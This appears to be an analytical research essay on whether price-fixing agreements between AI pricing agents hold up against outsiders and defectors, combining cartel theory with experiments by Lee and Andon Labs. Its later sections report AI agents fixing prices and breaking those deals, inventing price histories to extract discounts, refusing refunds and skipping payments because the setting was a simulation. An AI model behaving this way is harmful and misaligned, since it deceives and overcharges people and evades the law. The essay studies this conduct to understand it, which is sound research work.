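In this market, the argument is right that the outsider does better than the members, earning 0.159 while each of them earns 0.112. But the outsider does not take enough business to make the agreement unprofitable. The members still earn more than the 0.081 they would each get without it, so they have no reason to give it up. The outsider would also have earned more by joining, since all four would then have earned 0.201 each.

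The members survive because some buyers prefer their products even at a higher price. They also respond to the outsider by charging 1.59 instead of 2.05. If they had stayed at 2.05 while the outsider charged its best price of 1.605, they would each have earned 0.103, still more than 0.081. The outsider could push their profits to 0.079, just below 0.081, by cutting its price to 1.50, but this would reduce its own profit from 0.355 to 0.342. An outsider that wants only profit would not do this, but one that wants market share or wants the agreement to collapse might.

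Whether the agreement lasts depends on how sellers decide what to do. A member that compares its own prospects will stay, because leaving would reduce the number of members from three to two and give it 0.099 instead of 0.112. But an owner who copies whichever seller earns the most will see the outsider earning 0.159 and leave. The two remaining members then earn 0.088 and the outsiders 0.099, so another owner copies the outsiders, and all four sellers end up with 0.081, less than any of them earned when there were three members. Competition that replaces lower earners with copies of higher earners has the same effect. An agreement that makes its members better off can therefore still fail if owners judge their agents by how their earnings rank against those of other sellers.

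Members can also threaten to go back to competing unless the outsider joins. Competing would reduce the outsider's profit from 0.159 to 0.081, but it would also reduce each member's profit by 0.031 a round. The outsider may therefore reasonably doubt that they would carry out the threat, especially if it expects them to reconsider after a few bad rounds.

### Identical goods

The argument is much stronger when buyers see no difference between the products. If three of the vending machines keep to $3.00 and a fourth charges $2.90, the fourth takes all hundred customers, provided it holds enough cans. The members then earn nothing by holding their price, so they will either match the outsider or go out of business.

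Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, proved how far prices fall in a market of this kind when some sellers stop using their AI agents. *N* sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, at prices between 0 and 1. The seller with the lowest price gets all the sales, and sellers who tie share them. At first, all the sellers use AI agents, whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium over the whole series of rounds, so none of them could gain noticeably by changing its strategy alone. Then one seller switches off its agent and sets prices by hand.

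Collina and colleagues call this a defection, and they assume that the human follows a no-regret strategy. A seller's regret is the most it could have earned by charging one fixed price against the prices its rivals actually charged, minus what it really earned. A strategy is no-regret if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rivals do. For instance, if always charging 0.40 would have earned 0.20 a round, a no-regret seller must also end up averaging at least about 0.20. To do this, the seller only has to keep moving towards prices that would have done well, without needing to understand its rivals' threats.

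Suppose the agents all charge 1 and threaten to charge 0 forever if anyone charges less. A no-regret seller soon undercuts them, and the price falls to 0. But the agents can make a milder threat that still deters one another. With four sellers, each earns 0.25 when they share the sales at a price of 1, so threatening to charge 0.25 is enough. A no-regret seller that triggers this threat learns to take all the sales by charging just under 0.25, and the price stays there.

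Agents can keep the price higher still, up to a limit, by choosing their punishing prices at random. If the agreement splits the profit equally, each seller earns at most 1/*N*. A seller that defects cannot earn more than about 1/*N* either, because otherwise the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. With four sellers, that is 0.25. If the rivals' lowest price were above 0.50 in more than half of the rounds, the defector could have earned more than 0.25 by always charging 0.50, and a no-regret seller would have learned to do so. In general, the rivals' lowest price can be above *p* in at most a fraction 1/(*Np*) of the rounds. Adding up these limits for every price between 0 and 1 gives an average price of at most (1 + ln *N*)/*N*, where ln is the natural logarithm.

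Collina and colleagues also constructed an equilibrium that reaches this limit. Their general theorem covers any defector that previously earned no more than the median seller, who could have earned up to about 2/*N*. The price still falls with *N* at the same rate, but the proven limit is looser, at (2 ln *N* + 4)/*N*. The table shows both limits as a share of the maximum price, for many rounds and very small price steps.

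| Sellers | Limit if the sellers had earned equal profits | Limit from the general proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | None below the maximum |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.13 |

One defection can therefore bring prices close to the competitive level in a market of a hundred sellers, but it may leave them well above it in a market of four. The condition about the median is also needed. Collina and colleagues give an example in which the highest earner defects and the price stays close to 1. That seller was already an outsider in practice, because it had always charged one step less than everyone else and the others threatened only each other.

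With several defectors, the limit on the average price no longer depends on how many other sellers there are or what strategies they use. If *M* sellers follow no-regret strategies, the average price is at most *M*/*e*^(*M*−1) times the maximum, where *e* is about 2.718.

| Defectors | Limit on the price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

The defectors bring down the price by undercutting one another, so the other sellers cannot stop it from falling. The limit for two defectors (0.74) is looser than the limit for one defector among ten equal sellers (0.33) because it holds however the other sellers behave.

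### Agents that adapt

With a single defector, prices fall because the other agents stick to strategies they chose before anyone defected. They carry out threats meant to hold that seller to the agreement, even though it doesn't respond to them. Collina and colleagues also considered agents that know who has defected and settle on a new equilibrium. These agents can keep charging 1, punish one another for any price cut, and ignore the defector. The defector learns to charge just under 1, so the price stays close to the maximum however many sellers there are.

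The defector also takes every sale, so the agents that keep the high price earn nothing from it. Customers would see a cartel price, but the members would have no agreement that benefits them. Collina and colleagues partly answer this with another equilibrium for markets with at least four sellers. In it, one agent competes with the defector by drawing its prices at random, while the rest keep their price at 1. The agents' combined profit then stays above a fixed amount even as the number of sellers grows.

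That result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem does not establish how large the amount is, and the agent that competes with the defector collects it. The others keep charging 1 because they would be punished for doing anything else. The agreement would pay all of them only if they took turns or shared the money.

It is unclear which version describes AI agents better. A pricing algorithm whose training is finished may be unable to change its old threats. A language model can read that a new seller has arrived and ignore it, bargain with it or lower its own price, much as the three members in Lee's market did when they moved to 1.59. Collina and colleagues expect agents to get better at this as they become more capable. But outsiders may improve too, and a no-regret seller is not very sophisticated. A seller that looked further ahead might avoid undercutting to preserve the high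 price, or it might undercut deliberately to drive the others out.

### How many members are too many?

Economists studied the outsider problem long before AI agents. In *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973), Selten asked how many competitors it takes before they stop cooperating. To study outsiders alone, he assumed that firms could not break their agreements. In his model, "nobody can be forced to come to the bargaining table". Each firm first decides whether to take part in negotiations, without knowing what the others will do. Those that take part can agree on binding limits on their output, and then every firm chooses how much to produce.

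He found that five firms are the dividing line between groups small enough to cooperate and groups that are too large. Some arithmetic on his model shows why. If every firm joins the agreement, their combined profit is 1/4 in his units, which is 1/12 each for three firms and 1/20 each for five. If one firm stays out while the others limit their output, it earns 1/16, however many others there are. Joining is therefore more profitable than being the only outsider when there are three firms, equally profitable when there are four, and less profitable when there are five.

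The same test can be applied to Lee's market by adding sellers with the same formula. With four sellers, a seller earns 0.201 inside a complete agreement and 0.159 as the only outsider. With seven, it earns about 0.1304 inside and 0.1298 outside. With eight, it earns 0.117 inside and 0.124 outside, so each seller would prefer that the other seven agree without it. The limit is a little higher than in Selten's model, but in both cases the advantage of staying out grows with the number of sellers. An agreement that works among four AI agents may therefore fail among eight, even if the agents are otherwise the same.

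An agreement can still hold in a large group. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models industries where some firms form a cartel and set the price, while outsiders accept that price and sell as much as they like at it. The goods are identical, but each additional unit costs more to make, so an outsider stops expanding when the cost of the next unit reaches the price. Outsiders always earn more than members in this model. The economist George Stigler noticed this problem in 1950, writing that the promoter of a merger gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

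But d'Aspremont and colleagues pointed out that the price drops when a member leaves and the cartel shrinks, so a member thinking of leaving should compare its profit with what it would earn outside at that lower price, not with what outsiders earn now. They call a cartel internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. A stable cartel can be built by starting with one firm and adding another whenever an outsider would gain by joining. Each firm that joins earns more inside, so it has no reason to leave, and the process stops when no other firm wants to join or all have joined. An industry with a finite number of identical firms therefore always has a stable cartel.

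A stable cartel may not raise the price much. In their example, each firm's cost of producing *q* units is *q*²/2, and demand grows in proportion to the number of firms. The only stable cartel has three members, whether there are four firms or a hundred. Their formulas imply that three members out of four raise the price from 0.50 to 0.58, while three out of a hundred raise it to about 0.5001. If there are so many firms that no single one affects the price, no cartel is stable, because a member can leave and earn the outsiders' higher profit without lowering the price.

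International treaties have the same difficulty, because no authority can make a country sign. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements that countries keep only because it is in their own interest. One model resembles a cartel with outsiders. In the other, countries deal with each other repeatedly, and the agreement has to hold even though they are tempted to call off a punishment once it harms them too. The members' threat to go back to competing has the same weakness. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

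Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation, to deal with outsiders, and compliance, to deal with cheaters. Trade restrictions could do both by making it expensive to stay out or to break the rules, but Barrett warned that severe ones may be neither believable nor legitimate. He recommended splitting the problem into separate agreements, such as one for each greenhouse gas. Similarly, AI agents that cannot agree on every standard might agree on one that is easy to check, though enough of them would still have to join.

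### Small outsiders and new entrants

An outsider that can serve only a few customers does much less damage. Suppose the fourth vending machine holds 40 cans a day. It charges $2.90, sells out and earns $76. The other 60 customers buy from the three members at $3.00, so each member sells 20 cans and earns $40. The outsider has no reason to join, because a quarter of the market at the agreed price would earn it only $50. But the members can tolerate the outsider, because $40 a day is far more than each would earn in a price war.

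AI agents may be less limited in this way than vending machines, since a company can run more copies of an agent as demand grows. But the supply of what the agent sells may still be limited. An agent that books hotel rooms cannot sell more rooms than the hotel has, while an agent that sells advice or written text can expand until it runs short of computing power.

Free entry is harder to survive, because even if each outsider is tolerable, the next one may not be. Suppose it costs 0.07 a round to stay in Lee's market. If four sellers compete, each earns 0.081 and comes out slightly ahead. A fifth would earn only 0.062, so it stays away. Now let the four agree to maximise their combined profit. A fifth seller can earn 0.146 as an outsider, so it enters. A sixth can still earn 0.080, so it enters too. A seventh would earn only 0.057 and stays away. By then each member earns 0.062, which is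 less than the cost of staying in the market and less than the 0.081 it would have earned if the four had never agreed. (These figures are arithmetic from the same formula.)

Letting the newcomers join the agreement only slows this down. Sellers in a complete agreement earn a combined 0.80 when there are four of them, 0.85 with five and 0.88 with six, so each seller's share falls from 0.201 to 0.169 and then to 0.147. The high price will keep attracting new sellers, whose competition undermines the agreement, as long as a share is worth more than the cost of entry.

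Whether an agreement lasts therefore often depends mainly on whether anyone can keep outsiders away. A marketplace that checks every seller before listing it can apply the standard to newcomers too, as California did with cars. The agents themselves usually can't keep outsiders away unless they control something that every competitor needs. The table shows whether the argument's premises hold in each setting.

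| Setting | Premises that fail | What happens to the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Four differing products, rivals can see prices | Cheating and staying out both cost more than they gain; an outsider takes too little business | It can last, unless owners copy the top earner |
| Identical goods, one outsider able to serve everyone | None, unless someone can bind or exclude the outsider | It stops paying its members |
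| Identical goods, outsider with limited capacity | The outsider takes too little business | It can last, with the outsider earning more than the members |
| Many sellers, no new entrants | Outsiders may still leave enough business for a small group | A small agreement may last but hardly changes the price |
| Free entry at low cost | None in the long run, unless someone controls entry | New sellers compete away the members' gains |
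| A marketplace that checks every seller | Someone can bind or exclude outsiders | It can last if the checks detect cheating |

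## Experiments on price agreements between competing AI agents

In theory, a seller that undercuts a price agreement profits immediately but loses profit later if its rivals notice and respond. Real agents may never reach an agreement, may fail to see that undercutting would be profitable, or may ignore a rival that does it. To test the theory, an experiment has to record whether the agents reached an agreement, whether any of them undercut it, and how the others responded, but few experiments record all three.

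The research that Lee continues began with much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed that two programs learning by trial and error could arrive at high prices without communicating, and that they punished price cuts before returning to the high price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same market. These agents also reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had mentioned coordination to them.

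### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations that had started to use pricing software. According to Lee's summary of the main result, margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

The result points to weaker competition between the two stations, because a single adopter should also have gained if the software had only helped stations judge their customers better. It also fits the argument about outsiders, since one station without the software was enough to keep margins down. But that station was half the market, so the result is weak evidence about a lone outsider among ten sellers. The researchers also could not see how the programs would have responded to a price cut, and they had to infer which stations used the software from sudden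 changes in how a station set its prices.

Software can also raise prices without anything like an agreement. Brown and MacKay (2023) found that all sellers' prices rise when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. This is likely because a slow seller gains little from a price cut that a faster rival will match almost immediately.

### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game in which each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate on who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

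Agents that can talk to each other can agree on prices very quickly. Anthropic reports no difference between small and large groups, although in Selten's model eight firms should already be too many for all of them to join an agreement. But agreeing on a price floor is easier than keeping to it. Anthropic does not say whether any agent later sold below the floor, and the argument about undercutting depends on this.

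When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. It may well be, but matching prices alone don't show it, because sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete fully. The price level would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report it. The board did make every price cut visible to everyone, the condition under which Stigler expected collusion to work best.

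### Four models in eleven markets

Lee's experiment provides more evidence about undercutting because it tracked how each seller reacted to its rivals' prices. The agents competed in the market described in the previous section, where four sellers offer similar products, the competitive price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and a Flash model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each was its maker's cheapest model, and Lee ran it at the lowest available reasoning level.

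Every round, each agent saw all four prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it had written to itself the round before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of undercutting or coordination. The agents could not communicate, and they did not know the demand formula or the number of rounds.

Lee tested 11 combinations of these models and ran each one 20 times for 200 rounds. The table covers the last 50 rounds of each run. "Share of the gain" is how much of the possible benefit from collusion the sellers captured, where zero is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the joint-monopoly profit. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 rounds.

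| Sellers | Share of the gain | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
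| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

Four Claude sellers usually settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds and stayed there. Four Gemini sellers also settled early, but in four of the 20 runs they got stuck at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent opened. That price is too high even for a cartel because, by Lee's formula, about 93 per cent of potential buyers then buy nothing, and each seller earns 0.034 a round, less than half of what it would earn by competing. A seller that alone cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54, sixteen times as much. In their notes, the agents described the 3.00 price as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had any reason to leave.

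Half of the markets with DeepSeek agents ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half ended at prices between 1.6 and 2.2. The agents' notes described both outcomes as tacit collusion, so the notes alone are weak evidence of it.

On average, the GPT sellers earned less than they would have by competing, while their customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. In 14 of 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule about staying close to the other sellers' prices, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. A measure of collusion based on profit alone would have classified this market as competitive.

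Mixing models did not in itself make collusion harder. Sellers in mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the gain on average, against 40 per cent in single-model markets, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Which models were mixed mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude always at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped, so markets that started at higher prices tended to settle at higher prices. Two Gemini sellers raised a market with two DeepSeek sellers to 73 per cent of the gain.

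However, the individual comparisons between mixed and single-model markets are weak evidence. Lee made seven, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only the market with one seller of each model differed clearly from the single-model average, and only on one of two tests. The effect of mixing Gemini with GPT changed direction between the first ten runs and the last ten.

The evidence that GPT sellers kept prices from settling is much stronger. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 without one. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices changing even in a market with two Gemini sellers, although prices nearly always settled when Gemini sellers competed only with each other. The GPT agents moved their prices slightly towards their rivals' every round, and the other agents treated this as a signal and responded, so prices kept changing.

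### Price cuts that nobody answered

Lee also recorded how each seller responded when a rival first priced at least a cent below it. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round about half the time, and DeepSeek sellers did so 63 per cent of the time. After round 30, the figures fell to 18 per cent for Claude, 22 for Gemini and 31 for DeepSeek.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* tests whether sellers respond to a price cut strongly enough to make it unprofitable. For many of these high prices, the response was too weak. Suppose all four sellers charge 1.91, the average in Claude markets. Lee's formula implies that one of them could earn 12 per cent more by dropping to 1.85, or about 50 per cent more by dropping to 1.54, as long as the others did not respond. Prices seem to have stayed high mostly because the agents had stopped changing them, rather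 than because they would have punished a price cut.

This partly supports and partly weakens the argument about outsiders. A competitor that understood the market could probably have taken a lot of business before anyone reacted. But no agent in these markets understood it that well, so the prices held for 150 rounds even though the agents hardly defended them. Agents that ignore a six-cent cut may also respond to a forty-cent one, and Lee did not add a seller instructed to undercut the rest.

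DeepSeek came closest to that role. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller gets about 27 per cent more customers than a Gemini seller. The DeepSeek sellers captured 87 per cent of the possible gain and the Gemini sellers 59 per cent.

Gemini, which did most to raise prices, therefore earned the least of the three models that colluded. When two models shared a market, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee reports the same order for the market with one seller of each model, but Claude actually earned slightly more than DeepSeek there, so the order of the top two is less certain than the rest. The price leadership model of d'Aspremont and colleagues predicts this pattern, in which the leader keeps the price up and the followers sell just below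 it.

Gemini's sellers had reason to put up with this because they still earned far more than the competitive profit, much like the three members who put up with an outsider in the previous section.

Lee's conclusion that collusion is a property of the model is probably too strong. Bichler and colleagues got both high and near-competitive prices from the same kind of model by changing what it read and how it chose its price, while Lee used a single prompt. Lee acknowledges this limitation and expects the ranking of models to go out of date quickly. Lee's models were also weak and had almost no room to reason. A stronger model might work out that cutting its price would be profitable, or that it should punish a competitor for doing so.

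### A year of vending machines

Andon Labs has tested stronger models in Vending-Bench Arena, the contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor. The agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. Over 2026, their willingness to fix prices changed a good deal from one set of models to the next.

| Round | Competitors | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals |
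| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three made agreements and broke some |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None |

In February, according to the newsletter Inc., Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2's agent, which went by the name Owen Johnson. The terms, according to the blog Claude World, were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When the others agreed, Opus 4.6 wrote "My pricing coordination worked!", although at that point it had only three promises and not a working cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had.

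*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena games. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered offering a rival the same thing as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". In 24 further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, so the gap is weak evidence at best that Fable 5 is more collusive. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them concerned coordination.

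GPT-5.5 refused every invitation in the June games, so it was in effect an outsider. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals. That fits the theory that outsiders do better than the members who hold prices up, but Fable 5 may also have been worse at the business, since it earned less than the older Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine with no competitors.

### What happened to the July agreements

The business magazine Inc. Russia describes the first of the July games, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle. Each bottle cost them $1.50. As soon as the others accepted, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

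GPT-5.6 Sol had an incentive to undercut Opus 5 because a one-cent price cut only reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and won it Opus 5's water customers. This is close to the case of identical goods. But Opus 5 quickly noticed that its own sales had vanished, and its response ended the advantage after one day. At that point, customers had saved one cent a bottle.

The complaint achieved nothing. TechRepublic reports that every message to the management got the same automatic reply that someone "may or may not" act on the report. With nobody to enforce a deal, the agents could respond only by changing their own prices.

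Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 suggested dividing the products among the machines and setting minimum prices, while planning to cut its own prices on the most profitable items. It also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offered them discounts only if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. A seller that supplies its rivals can punish one that breaks an agreement by withholding goods as well as by matching its price.

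The three models together broke 14 agreements in six games. The counts do not show which model was least reliable, because Opus 5 may also have made more agreements than the others. The goal also matters because, according to TechRepublic, each model was supposed to make more money than the others, and an agreement that raised everyone's profit equally did not help it do that.

Opus 5 broke agreements but did not win the contest. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Accounts of the July games, including TechRepublic's, often give a figure of $11,182, but that is Opus 5's average balance over five runs in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which each model runs a single machine with no rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 in that test. Both models therefore earned much less when competing than alone,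 despite their cartels, though some of the loss comes from sharing customers.

### The models that refused

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four games from the September round. In these games, by contrast, none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing about thirty times and rejected it every time, the opposite of how its immediate predecessor, Opus 5, behaved. It was still dishonest in other ways, inventing price histories to get discounts from suppliers and refusing refunds.

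GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in these games, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three did better than the winner in July. This shows that agents can make good money on the same kind of street without a cartel, but it does not prove that the July cartels failed to raise profits, because the models were different.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also makes it hard to predict from the payoffs alone whether competing agents will try to fix prices. Opus 5.5 evidently saw the opportunity, since it kept returning to the idea, but it declined, most likely because it was trained differently. In a group that includes such a model, at least one agent will stay out of a price agreement from the start, and because it refuses on principle, a larger share of the profit won't persuade it to join.

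### Banning collusion in the prompt

In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), which Lee summarises, an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between AI agents, but prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not. The agents acted for two companies that each chose how much to produce, and the price depended on the total. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They did 90 runs under each condition, with no restraint, with the prohibition in the prompt, or with external enforcement.

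The vending machine experiments suggest one reason, which is that the models already knew about the rule. Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and later considered it under another name. Opus 5 recognised at one point that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but still proposed similar arrangements afterwards.

A prohibition is also hard to apply when agents coordinate without communicating. In another study that Lee describes, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave two companies the same two products, and each company could make one of them more cheaply than the other company could. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 divided the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the product that the other made at lower cost. An agent could treat this as merely specializing in what it did best.

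Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Together with Lee's results, this makes it unlikely that a market would stay competitive just because sellers bought their pricing agents from different suppliers. Whether it did would depend on which agents they bought.

### What simulated markets leave out

Agents in these simulations often know that nothing is at stake. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Inc. Russia reports that the models in the July games also knew they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that the test may show how an agent would treat a real customer, or only how it acts when it thinks nobody can get hurt. An agent that thinks it is playing a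 game may collude and cheat more freely than it would in business, while one that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual.

The fixed set of sellers is a larger problem for the argument about outsiders. In Lee's markets and in the Arena, the same sellers stay from the first day to the last, so no newcomer installs a fourth machine and undercuts a profitable $2.15 floor by selling at $2.00. These experiments therefore test cheating by members and, in GPT-5.5's case, refusal by a competitor that was there from the start, but not free entry, which is the hardest case for any agreement.

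The experiments also leave out the agents' owners. A company would probably overrule or replace an agent whose price had drifted to a level that drove away most of its customers, so the worst of the GPT markets might not last long outside a laboratory. But an owner might leave an agent alone if it held a profitable price, even if collusion was keeping that price high for customers.

Real markets also contain regulators, lawsuits and customers who remember being overcharged, any of which could make collusion less attractive. Lee's simulated buyers respond only to current prices, and a management that never acts is a poor model of a competition authority. But a real pricing agent might run for years rather than 200 rounds, which could favor collusion by giving it far more time to learn how its rivals respond.

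Andon Labs has begun to give agents real businesses to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where treating customers badly has real consequences. But these agents compete only with businesses run by people, so they provide no evidence of how two agents would treat each other. The German petrol stations are still the closest thing to evidence on that from an actual market.

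## What can hold an agreement together

When GPT-5.6 Sol sold drinks a cent below the price floor it had proposed, its rivals could respond only by cutting their own prices. Firms that deal with strangers usually want more protection, so they sign contracts or check a partner's record first. AI agents could do the same, and they might also use methods that people can't, such as reading each other's code. Most of these methods work against agents that break an agreement, but only a few work against agents that never joined it.

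In one simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players holds 1 point and can give it up so that the other receives 2. If both give, each ends up with 2, and if neither gives, each keeps 1. If only one gives, the giver ends up with 0 and the other with 3.

### Contracts with penalties

Suppose the two players sign a contract under which anyone who keeps its point pays the other player 2. If one keeps and the other gives, the keeper now earns 3 − 2 = 1 and the giver earns 0 + 2 = 2. If both keep, the payments cancel and each earns 1. If both give, neither pays and each earns 2. Giving therefore earns 2 whatever the other player does, while keeping earns 1, so both give. Any payment above 1 would also make giving the better choice.

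Someone has to notice a breach and collect the penalty. Courts do this for ordinary contracts, but they won't enforce an agreement to fix prices. Sellers can therefore use contracts more easily to enforce an agreement to describe their products honestly than one to set a minimum price. Agents could instead leave deposits with software that pays out automatically, if the software can detect what each agent did.

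Consent from every player also matters. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that players who commit to side payments unilaterally do not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Later proposals therefore often require everyone to accept a contract before it takes effect.

A contract does not bind an outsider, but members can pay one to sign. In Lee's market with eight sellers, a lone outsider earns 0.124 a round and would earn 0.117 as a member. Its refusal costs each of the other seven about 0.054, so they could easily make up the difference. But then each of the seven could hold out for the same deal. Giving all eight sellers 0.124 would take 0.99 a round, and a complete agreement earns them only 0.94 between them. (These figures are arithmetic from Lee's formula.)

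### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who hands over its decision, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the small dilemma, the plan could be to give on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to keep the point for a player who delegates alone. Two players who delegate get 2 each. If one delegates and the other keeps its point, the one who keeps gets only 1, because the mediator keeps the delegating player's point too. Delegating never earns less than keeping. Nobody has to detect a breach or collect a fine, because a player who has delegated can no longer cheat.

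Tewolde and colleagues compare this to drivers who let a navigation system choose their routes. Sellers could similarly let one pricing service set all their prices, although a competition authority would probably treat that as a cartel.

A mediator can adjust its members' prices when a seller stays outside the agreement, but it can't make that seller delegate. In Lee's four-seller market, it could lower the three members' price from 2.05 to 1.59 and keep their profit at 0.112 each. A plan to cooperate only if everyone delegates works well with two players, but in a larger market it would let one outsider end the agreement for everybody.

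### Reputation

If agents keep changing partners, the victim of a cheater may never meet it again, so any punishment has to come from agents that have only seen the cheater's record. That record can mislead if it shows only what each agent did, because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known cheater will also appear to have defected. In theory, a fuller record that also shows whom each agent was dealing with should help.

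Agents also need to see who did what. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource over ten rounds. The prompt explained how lower bids would benefit everyone and told the agents to punish exploitation. Two agents learned to bid low. Larger groups did too when they could see every bid, but not when they could see only the total. Because the prompt told the agents so much, this is better evidence of what information agents need to cooperate than of how cooperative these agents were.

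A bad record can hurt an agent that never joined the agreement, as long as the people reading the record care about the standard. Shoppers who learn that a seller ignores refund requests may go elsewhere, but if they learn that it undercuts a price floor, they will buy from it. Newcomers have no record, and a cheater may be able to come back under a new name.

### Testing the devices on six models

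*CoopEval* tests these devices, along with plain repetition, on six model set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games, with instructions to maximise their own points in each. One was the small dilemma above, and another was a three-player version in which players contribute to a common fund. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, both receive the lower price, and whoever named the higher one pays the other $2.

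In the tests of repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and the models saw the last three rounds. In the tests of contracts and mediators, every agent drafted a proposal, the agents voted, and the winning proposal became available in the game. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

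| Device | All six equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
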